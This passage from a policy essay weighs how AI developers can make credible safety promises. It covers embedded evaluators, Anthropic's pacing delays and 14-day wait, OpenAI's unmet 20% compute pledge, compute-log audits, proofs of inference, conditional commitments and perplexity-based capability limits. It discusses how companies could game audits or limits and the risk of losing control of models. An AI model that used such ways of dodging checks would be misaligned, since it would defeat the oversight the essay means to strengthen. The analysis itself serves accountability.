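All of this access was for particular projects. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have publicly backed the idea of embedding evaluators. Musk and Altman did so within hours of Amodei's pledge. Their support commits them to little until they name an evaluator and publish the terms. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

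### Terms a developer should offer

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its audits should publish its contract with the evaluator. The contract should name the evaluator and run for a fixed period, perhaps two years. The company should be able to end it early only with the approval of a body that management doesn't control, and that body should publish the reasons for its decision. The company should pay any costs into a fund at the start, so that a bad report can't reduce the evaluator's income. Each member of the evaluator's team should declare any financial interests in the company and close relationships with its staff.

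The contract should list the systems and records the evaluators can use, since "employee-like" access could mean a senior researcher's access or a receptionist's. The list should cover unreleased models, training records, compute allocation, and security and incident reports. The evaluators should choose whom to interview, hold the interviews without a manager present, and keep a public count of the requests the company refuses. The company should tell them about any serious incident within, say, 72 hours.

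The company should have no veto over what the evaluators publish. It could have 14 days to propose redactions for reasons set out in the contract, and a neutral expert could decide disputes. The evaluators should always be free to state their conclusions, describe in general terms what the company removed, and say how much each conclusion depends on the removed material. The company's board should receive the unredacted report. For matters too sensitive to publish, a second evaluator could examine the same evidence and state publicly whether it agrees with the first, so that readers don't have to rely on one team's judgement.

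Developers have good reason to ask auditors for strong security in return for access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May they probed its systems and found an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but regards both incidents as near misses. Its confidentiality rules already limit knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers who need it and require codenames for those models (METR, 2026). A contract could also require evaluators to keep the most sensitive material on company equipment, as long as the company doesn't read their notes.

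Finally, the company should promise a written public reply to each serious finding by a fixed date, stating what it will change or why it disagrees. These terms would make it much harder for the company to quietly ignore the evaluators' advice, though none would force the company to follow it. A careful developer would have to spend some staff time, accept a greater risk of leaks and give up the ability to end an awkward relationship easily.

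### Signs that an audit is for show

Outsiders can learn a good deal from the terms of an auditor's access before they read any findings. They should be wary if a company announces an auditor but won't publish the contract, or describes the access only vaguely. A narrow scope is another warning sign, especially if the auditors can examine released models but not the stronger ones that staff use internally. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a short pilot, but the company should then give a date when full access will begin.

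How much a company can claim from an audit depends partly on the size of the audit team. Two people can test one monitoring system in a few weeks, but a company overstates their work if it presents it as an audit of the company's safety as a whole. A company also overstates an audit if it cites the report after replacing the models that the auditors examined.

Redactions become a bad sign when the auditors can't say how much the company removed or whether it affected their conclusions, or when the public version sounds more confident than the private one. The company should explain frequent changes of auditor, particularly after a critical report. If a company keeps disclosing serious incidents while its auditors never find anything wrong, the auditors are probably looking in the wrong places or the company is choosing where they look.

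## Accepting delays and reserving compute for safety

An audit can show that a company is careful without requiring it to give up much. A developer can offer more direct evidence by accepting a slower schedule, setting compute aside for safety research or leaving a dangerous skill out of its models. It can make these sacrifices without anyone else's agreement. But outsiders can treat such a sacrifice as a costly signal only if they know roughly how much the company gave up, which depends on what it would otherwise have done.

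### Anthropic's November measures

In his second pacing essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two delays. One is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

The other delay affects pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, according to Amodei, no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend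 it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It also limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. That restriction is more relevant to the risk of losing control of a model than a delayed product launch is.

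Amodei describes these measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". The waiting period is not yet in Anthropic's scaling policy, so the company could drop it without revising that policy.

### What the delays cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be about half its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic plans to build the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research, but will probably have less than a month to do so. A full six-week delay would be longer than that lead.

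However, the start date of one training run is a poor measure of a company's speed. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Lifland expects the company to recover nearly all of it. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the 42 days announced, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei's and Lifland's estimates are also about different things, since Amodei seems to mean the next model's schedule and Lifland means the date when AI becomes dangerous.

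A simple subtraction gives the time that a company really gives up:

time given up = announced delay − delay that would have happened anyway − time recovered later

In a hypothetical case, a company announces a 42-day delay. Its chips would have arrived 10 days late anyway, and research during the delay lets it finish 15 days faster, so it has given up 42 − 10 − 15 = 17 days. Outsiders usually learn only the announced length of the delay.

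The financial cost is just as hard to see. The company can use the chips meant for a postponed run to serve paying customers or run other experiments. Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic's announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, while it faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports a rise of about 8% in early trading.

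One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors reward safety delays, especially as the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. If investors do reward them, a careless company also has a reason to announce delays, which makes them weaker evidence of care. A company can lose speed even when its share price rises, so outsiders should ask for a direct measure of its speed.

### Is 14 days too short?

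Amodei wants legislation to impose a wait more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, during which a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve its successors. A qualified government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day delay per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. If Anthropic delays each generation by 14 days and nothing progresses in the meantime, the delays total 84 days. Häggström regards both assumptions as generous to Anthropic and thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

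The second assumption certainly overstates the lost time, because researchers can continue working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken about 9.3 days (14 ÷ 1.5) with the new one, so they lose about 4.7 days per wait, or 28 days over six waits. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 42 days in total. The total approaches 84 days only if the old model is almost useless by comparison.

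By the same arithmetic, the waits of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's legislative proposal would add up to between 360 and 540 days over six generations. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, which would take a wait of about 61 to 122 days per generation. By this measure, his proposed law could just reach the lower end of his target if research stopped completely during each wait, while Anthropic's pledge falls far short.

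Lifland's estimates come from a more detailed model of AI progress. They are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the company applies the wait consistently as AI takes over more research. The estimate for the longer wait also relies on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
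|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland calls the effect of the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and would extend even the 60–90 day wait. The 14-day wait would delay dangerous AI more than the six-week postponement of pretraining would, although it sounds like a smaller concession.

Anthropic presents the wait as an experiment and says the wait may grow longer. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. Lifland also sees value in the practice Anthropic gets from waiting. To carry out the wait, Anthropic has to restrict who can use a new model, decide which research counts as safety work and deal with staff who want exceptions. It would have to solve the same problems under a 90-day rule.

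Häggström rejects this reasoning on moral grounds, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. His argument is strong if Anthropic's restraint would postpone the disaster, and weaker if another company would cause it at about the same time. But it doesn't explain why a company acting alone should wait 14 days rather than 20 or 30. Anthropic could make the experiment more convincing by publishing how much each wait slowed its research and how many exceptions it granted, and by setting a date to decide on a longer wait. It could also let outside testers examine each model during the 14 days, so that the wait produces evidence about the model.

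### Would the delay have happened anyway?

Large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons, such as chips arriving behind schedule, engineers finding faults in the data, or an earlier model taking longer than planned. A company could describe such a delay as a safety measure without telling an outright lie, particularly if its staff did some useful security work in the meantime. As Mowshowitz notes, outsiders can't always see when circumstances have left Anthropic no choice.

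Anthropic announced on 30 November that a training run due in November would start in January, so the delay was already under way. Companies rarely publish the start dates of training runs in advance, so outsiders have no earlier schedule to check this against. The release pause is also hard to verify. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and a few quiet weeks might be normal after so many launches. Anthropic could resolve this by naming the launches it delayed and giving their original dates.

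To verify that a company delayed a training run, an outsider would need to see a plan written before the decision to delay. The company could give its training schedule to an outside evaluator every quarter and publish a digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint would not reveal the schedule, but it would let the evaluator detect any later changes. If the company then announced a six-week delay, the evaluator could confirm that the original schedule had training starting in November.

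A planned November start date does not by itself show that the company chose to delay, because it might have been unable to start then. The evaluator should check whether the chips were installed, the data ready and the software working in November. Purchase records and engineers' messages would help, and evaluators embedded in the company could read them without making them public. The evaluator should also find out how the company used the chips during the delay. If it spent those six weeks using them to improve an existing model by other methods, it continued its capabilities work and gave up much less than it announced.

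The condition for ending the delay also matters. Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied with its progress, and only Anthropic can judge that. A stronger promise would name the security standard or alignment result the company must reach and let an outsider confirm that it has done so. A delay that ends when the company meets a safety condition is harder to mistake for one caused by late chips than a delay that ends on a set date.

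### OpenAI's 20% promise

Companies can also promise computing power for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

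Both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn of Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The public learned of the shortfall because people left and talked, as OpenAI had published no figures that would have let an outsider notice it earlier.

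Even if OpenAI had kept the promise exactly, it would soon have meant much less than most people assumed, because the words "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity then, it promised 20. Once its capacity grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2% of the total.

The wording also leaves unclear whether the team would get 20 units every year or 20 units spread over four years. The table shows both readings for an imaginary company whose compute triples each year.

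| Year | Company's total compute | Share if safety gets 20 units every year | Share if safety gets 20 units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A team can plan around a fixed amount of compute, and twenty units may be plenty for some experiments. But a fixed amount becomes less adequate as models grow, because researchers need to study systems close to the frontier, which take more compute to train and run each year.

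### A compute pledge with a denominator

A better pledge would state the total from which the company calculates the percentage, define safety work and say who checks the result. One version might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

> Each calendar quarter, we will use at least 10% of our total compute for safety work, measured in chip-hours adjusted for the speed of each chip. Total compute includes all the chips we own, rent or borrow, whether they train models, run experiments or serve customers. Safety work is research whose main purpose is to detect, prevent or contain dangerous behaviour by AI models, or their catastrophic misuse. It does not include training models for sale or running the ordinary filters on our products. An outside auditor will inspect our records and publish the percentage within 45 days of the quarter's end. If we fall short, we will add twice the missing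 amount to the next quarter's target, and we will not start pretraining a new frontier model until we have provided that extra compute.

If this company used 1,000 units of compute in a quarter and only 60 went to safety, it would be 40 units short of its commitment. It would have to give safety an extra 80 units the next quarter and delay its next big training run. The company therefore has a reason to provide the compute on time, and OpenAI's promise gave OpenAI no such reason.

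Counting the compute used to serve customers as well as the compute used for training prevents the company from shrinking the total by classing experiments as customer service. But a surge in customers would then raise the safety budget even when researchers had no good use for the extra chips, and they might run pointless experiments to meet the target. The pledge could let researchers carry unused compute forward for two quarters, provided that the head of safety research, not the finance department, decides that they don't need it yet.

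Defining safety work is the hardest part. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. If all such work counts, a company could reach 10% without changing what it does. The auditor could report mixed projects separately and leave them out of the minimum. Anthropic needs a similar definition for its 14-day wait, because staff can use a new model for safety research from the first day, and some of what they learn may help build the next model.

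### Leaving a dangerous skill out

A developer can also give up some of a model's ability. Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data to limit misuse, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of the 90% it would have scored with that material. The company's previous model scored 30%.

A loss of 10 points doubles the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%. The company has given up 10 of the 60 points it could have gained over the previous model, or a sixth. The sacrifice makes the new model less dangerous than it might have been, but not safe, because it is still far better at hacking than the old one.

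If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a hacking test on the finished model and confirm the 80% result. The 90% figure is harder to check because outsiders would need a version trained with the missing material. The company could train that version and let a trusted tester compare the two models privately.

Removing hacking material from the training data suits a company that publishes its weights, because users can strip the filters from a model they run themselves but can't easily teach it what it never learned. They can still train it further on hacking material, so a tester could measure how much extra training restores the lost test score. If a few hours on one computer were enough, the protection would be slight.

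The commercial cost may be small if few customers want the missing skill. That would make the step easier for other developers to copy, which is good for safety, but it would also make the step weaker evidence that the company would accept a large loss.

### What technical checks can confirm

Companies already have much of the evidence for these promises in their records. A data centre's scheduling software typically logs which job ran on which chips, for how long and for which team. An auditor can examine the logs inside the company and publish only the percentage used for safety. To check that the logs are complete, the auditor multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the quarter. A company with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the logs should account for nearly all of them, including time when chips were idle or under repair. A 10% pledge would come to 21.6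 million chip-hours.

The auditor can closely check a random sample of the hours labelled as safety work. If 300 sampled hours contain no false labels, the auditor can rule out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of each day's log so that the auditor can detect any later changes.

Logs don't cover chips that the company hides. If it secretly rented another 50,000 chips, the real total would be 324 million chip-hours, and the safety share would be 6.7% instead of 10%. Invoices, bank records and electricity bills can expose some hidden computing, but a power meter shows only that chips are busy, not what they are doing.

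Companies can use cryptography to answer some narrower questions without revealing their secrets. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone performed a computation correctly. The proof can keep some inputs secret, in this case the model's weights.

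The company first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that binds it to specific model weights without revealing them. When the model answers a request, the company generates a proof that the committed weights produced the answer. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof, and the check would fail if the company had swapped in another model.

The FlashProve prototype is fast by the standards of the field. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing proof systems could need hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. FlashProve handled about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on a single chip, for a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof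 for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in roughly 20 seconds. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests.

The method still takes far too much compute to use on every reply. Its overhead is about 72 times the compute needed to run the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Proving a random sample of one reply in every 1,000 would add about 7%, as long as the company could reproduce the chosen replies exactly. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the three versions of the system, in the paper, the formal protocol and the running code, match each other, so someone has to compare them by hand.

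Proofs of this kind would help outside testers most. A tester could confirm that customers are getting the same model it examined, which companies now mostly ask people to trust. Anthropic suggests that the proofs could also help verify compliance with pacing rules. However, the proofs don't establish whether a model is safe, and FlashProve covers running a model but not training it, so it couldn't be used to verify that a pretraining run had started late.

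The 14-day wait is harder still to verify, because the company has to show that it did not use the new model for certain work. Proofs that an older model wrote some of the code don't rule out that the new one wrote the rest. Access records can show who used the new model and for what stated purpose. The rule must also specify when training ends, because developers usually refine a model for some time after pretraining. If the 14 days began before this refinement, they could run out before the model was very useful. If they began after it, staff might already have been using an unfinished version for research.

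A stricter system could require proof that an approved older model wrote each AI-written change to the company's training code, and auditors could check a sample. That would catch careless breaches and most automated ones. It wouldn't catch a researcher who asked the new model for an idea and typed the code by hand, so the company would still depend on staff who know the rule and will report colleagues who break it.

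## Making promises conditional on what rivals do

A company that delays its own work may lose ground to a less careful rival. It can limit that risk by promising to be careful only if its rivals are too, or by promising to give way to a rival that is both careful and ahead. Even a sincere promise of this kind may never require the company to do anything, because its conditions may never be met.

### How checking a rival changes the choice

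Suppose two companies each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. The payoffs below are invented, with company A's first.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best when both are careful. A company that is careful alone does worst, because its rival takes the market and the danger remains. A company that races alone gets a payoff of 3, less than if both were careful, because it also has to live with the danger.

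Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it is careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, if it races, so being careful is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If A thinks B is equally likely to race or be careful, A races, although it would rather they were both careful. B can reason the same way, so both may race because neither trusts the other.

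Now suppose an auditor examines B. The auditor never accuses a careful company and catches a racing one 80% of the time. Out of 100 companies like B, all 50 careful ones pass, and so do 10 of the 50 that race. A clean audit raises A's estimate of the chance that B is careful from 50% to 83% (50 out of 60), which is enough for A to choose caution. In this example, the auditor needs to catch only a little over half of the racing companies for A to make that choice. B needs similar evidence about A.

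If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and checking is no longer enough. Even if A is certain that B is careful, A will race and win.

The companies can solve this with conditional promises. Each agrees to be careful as long as the other is, and to race if it catches the other racing. Let *q* be the chance that B catches A before A has gained anything. Cheating is then worth 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) to A, or 5 − 3*q*, which is less than 4 if *q* is above one third. B has to catch A early, because an auditor who discovers a secret training run after the model is finished is too late to take away A's gain.

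### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. This merge-and-assist clause goes further than matching a rival's caution, although it doesn't require a formal merger. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the commitment because it feared that companies racing through the last stage of AGI development would have no time for adequate precautions.

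The Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It doesn't appoint anyone to estimate that chance or to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious, so OpenAI judges both. It also has no rule for a close race. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival meets the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could argue that the rival isn't ahead. If the rival had made the same promise, each company might have to help the other.

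In March 2026, OpenAI faced a public argument that its trigger had already been reached. Such an argument has to show that AGI is near, that a particular rival is ahead of OpenAI, and that the rival's values and safety practices are good enough. OpenAI could accept that AGI was less than two years away and still dispute the other conditions, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it.

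The clause does not appear in the principles that OpenAI published the next month. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he specifies no trigger for this and no duty to stop competing. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a wider shift from the Charter's concern with long-term risk towards AI's present effects on society. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work.

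Altman promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but his post mentions neither the Charter nor the clause. OpenAI had earlier made a series of concessions to California and Delaware, which had to decide in 2025 whether to oppose its restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's new for-profit company must publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A San Francisco court settles any disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't cancel this duty by publishing a different set of principles.

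The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, counts the Charter's promise to stop and assist among the regulators' gains. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But it adds that the promise would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

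The clause therefore seems to survive as a published principle that would be very hard to enforce. California would have a good case if OpenAI took the Charter down, but a much weaker one if it tried to make OpenAI help a rival, because publication is the only action the agreement clearly requires and the Charter leaves the specifics for later. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment in its first annual report on its mission and to describe its preparations. OpenAI could confirm the promise in one sentence, so naming outsiders to judge whether a rival qualified would be much better evidence that it meant to keep it.

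### Anthropic's three conditions

Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause and now has three commitments that apply only if rivals are behind or have taken comparable precautions. Two of them depend on "highly capable" models, meaning those past its AI research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
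| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

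The first two commitments leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic has three close rivals, two with excellent safeguards and one that is reckless. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its rivals are not all careful. A single rival that is reckless, or too secretive for Anthropic to assess its safeguards, is enough to release Anthropic from both commitments.

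Delaying can also end the first commitment. If Anthropic is three months ahead and delays for two, it may be only one month ahead afterward. It can then decide that this lead is no longer significant and proceed.

Anthropic decides for itself whether any of these situations has arisen. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information about its rivals and will have to use its best judgement.

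The reporting rules are also one-sided. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks its rivals pose, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. The policy doesn't require a comparison when the result might oblige Anthropic to hold back. Anthropic could correct this by stating in every Risk Report whether each of the three situations applies, and why.

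The first condition probably does not hold in December 2026. Anthropic's November announcement about its expected pace of research gives some reason to think that a highly capable model is coming soon, but Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor is close. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a huge recent improvement in OpenAI's models and a further gap between its latest released model and its next internal one.

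The second commitment needs strong evidence about every close competitor, which is hard to find even about OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI designated its Astra model as having critical cyber abilities before it updated its framework to specify the safeguards for such models. Outsiders know even less about some other developers.

The third commitment is the most likely to apply now, and it is the only one of the three that doesn't have to delay anything. OpenAI's precautions for Astra include isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. If Anthropic had strong evidence that one of these was significantly better than its own version and no more expensive, it would have to try to match it.

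Outside evaluators could make the other two more useful. An evaluator with access to several companies could report whether each company's safeguards meet a common standard, without revealing how those safeguards work. Anthropic could then agree to treat that report as the strong evidence its policy requires.

### Capability limits that everyone accepts

Companies might find it easier to agree on a limit to what their models can do than to judge each other's safeguards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen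 as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is lower for better models. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

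overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses in the table. The perplexities follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

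GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematics differ in loss by only 0.15, so companies would have to measure loss very precisely to enforce a limit.

Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. OpenAI therefore gives up some advantage by publishing them, which makes its commitment slightly more credible. OpenAI also says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair until somebody agrees on a number, though Pachocki does seem to want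 one. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We must establish a stopping point."

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. According to The Rupture Brief, each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scores can't be compared. Kaplan also warned that companies that limit only pretraining will turn to more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and that this may be more dangerous.

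OpenAI's record supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from training after the pretraining stage. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to train any model with a loss much below GPT-4's, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of that progress.

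The way a model divides text into tokens can also change the score. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 76. One divides it into 100 tokens, for an average loss of 0.76 per token. The other uses longer tokens and needs only 80, so its average is 0.95. If the agreed limit barred average losses below 0.80, the first model would break it and the second would look almost as weak as GPT-3.5. A company could also stay within the limit by testing its model on unusually messy code, which is harder to predict.

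A neutral body could solve much of this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character. It would also need to test the finished models, because loss doesn't measure what they gain from reinforcement learning. The limit would still be partly a guess. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's observation that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

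Perplexity may still be useful as one measure among several. Cotra, who works at METR, calls it a natural metric for setting limits in many possible pacing schemes. A colleague there thinks it is much better than compute alone, since developers now make much of their progress by using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz suggests starting with the trend within each company, which doesn't require comparable scales. Companies have at least begun to match each other's disclosures. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days after Pachocki published OpenAI's, though no contract required either to publish.

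### Drafting a merge-and-assist clause

A workable version of OpenAI's old promise would need to settle in advance most of what the Charter left for later. The terms below are illustrative.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | "The panel estimates at least a 50% chance that the rival will build AGI within two years, and finds that the rival is at least three months ahead of us." |
| Arbiter | "The panel has five experts with no financial interest in either company. It sees both companies' confidential evidence and decides by majority within 60 days." |
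| Qualifying rival | "The rival has passed an outside safety audit in the past six months, admits embedded evaluators, and agrees to spend the time it gains from our help on safety." |
| Assistance | "We stop training frontier models. We share our safety methods within 30 days and provide half our training compute for two years. Our safety staff may transfer if they wish." |
| Security | "We hand over no model weights. The rival uses our compute in our own data centres, under controls that the panel has approved." |
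| Payment | "The rival pays a price set by an independent valuer, in shares that carry no votes." |

The required lead prevents two companies from owing each other help, but it is hard to set. A clause that required a one-year lead would almost never apply, because the leading developers are so close together. If it required only a week's lead, a single good training run could end a company's independence. The contract would also need a list of tasks a system must do to count as AGI, because the panel couldn't measure "most economically valuable work" directly.

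The most important term is the rival's promise about how it will use the time. Without that promise, the assistance would only help the rival reach AGI sooner. Anthropic's first competitor-contingent commitment is a partial model, since it already describes a leader that delays until it can argue that the risk is contained. That commitment requires a clear lead. Anthropic would be closer to one if OpenAI stepped aside and helped it, although Google and others could still be close behind.

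Payment gives the trailing company a reason to keep its promise. In the payoff table, two racing companies get 2 each. Suppose a combined project, with nobody left to race, could be as careful as two careful companies and worth the same total of 8. The leader could pay the other company 3 and keep 5, leaving both better off than if they had raced. This works only if the two have no other serious rivals. A third company that kept racing would reduce the combined project's value and might leave too little to share.

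### Who should receive the compute

Lending compute to a rival can increase the danger even if the contract reserves it for safety. Suppose the rival uses 10 units of its own compute for safety and 90 for capabilities. It borrows 30 more for safety only, then moves its own 10 to capabilities. Safety work now has 30 units, not the 40 outsiders might have expected, and capabilities work has 100. The lender should require the rival to keep using as much of its own compute for safety as before, and an auditor should check the total.

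A company can also give compute to universities, nonprofits and government institutes that study AI safety. These donations don't need a trigger, an arbiter or a judgement about which rival is ahead, so a company could begin immediately. They also don't strengthen a competitor or leave fewer companies in charge of the technology. The donor might favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it, so an independent committee should choose the projects, and the researchers should be free to publish whatever they find. Some safety experiments need models with dangerous abilities, and the donor could reasonably require those experiments to run in a secure facility.

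A company that gives outside researchers 1% of its compute does something useful without giving up much. If it agrees to give half its training compute to a rival, it accepts that it may lose its main business. That would be a much stronger signal if outsiders expected the company to keep its promise, but the company would also have a strong reason to find a way out. A developer could sensibly make the smaller commitment now while it negotiates the larger one.

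### Contracts about a distant event

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, shows how a company might bind itself long before it knows whether its promise will apply. An AI developer would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an extraordinary share of the world economy. For example, a company might promise 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, a company that made a profit of $1.7 trillion would exceed the $1.2 trillion threshold by $500 billion and owe $100 billion.

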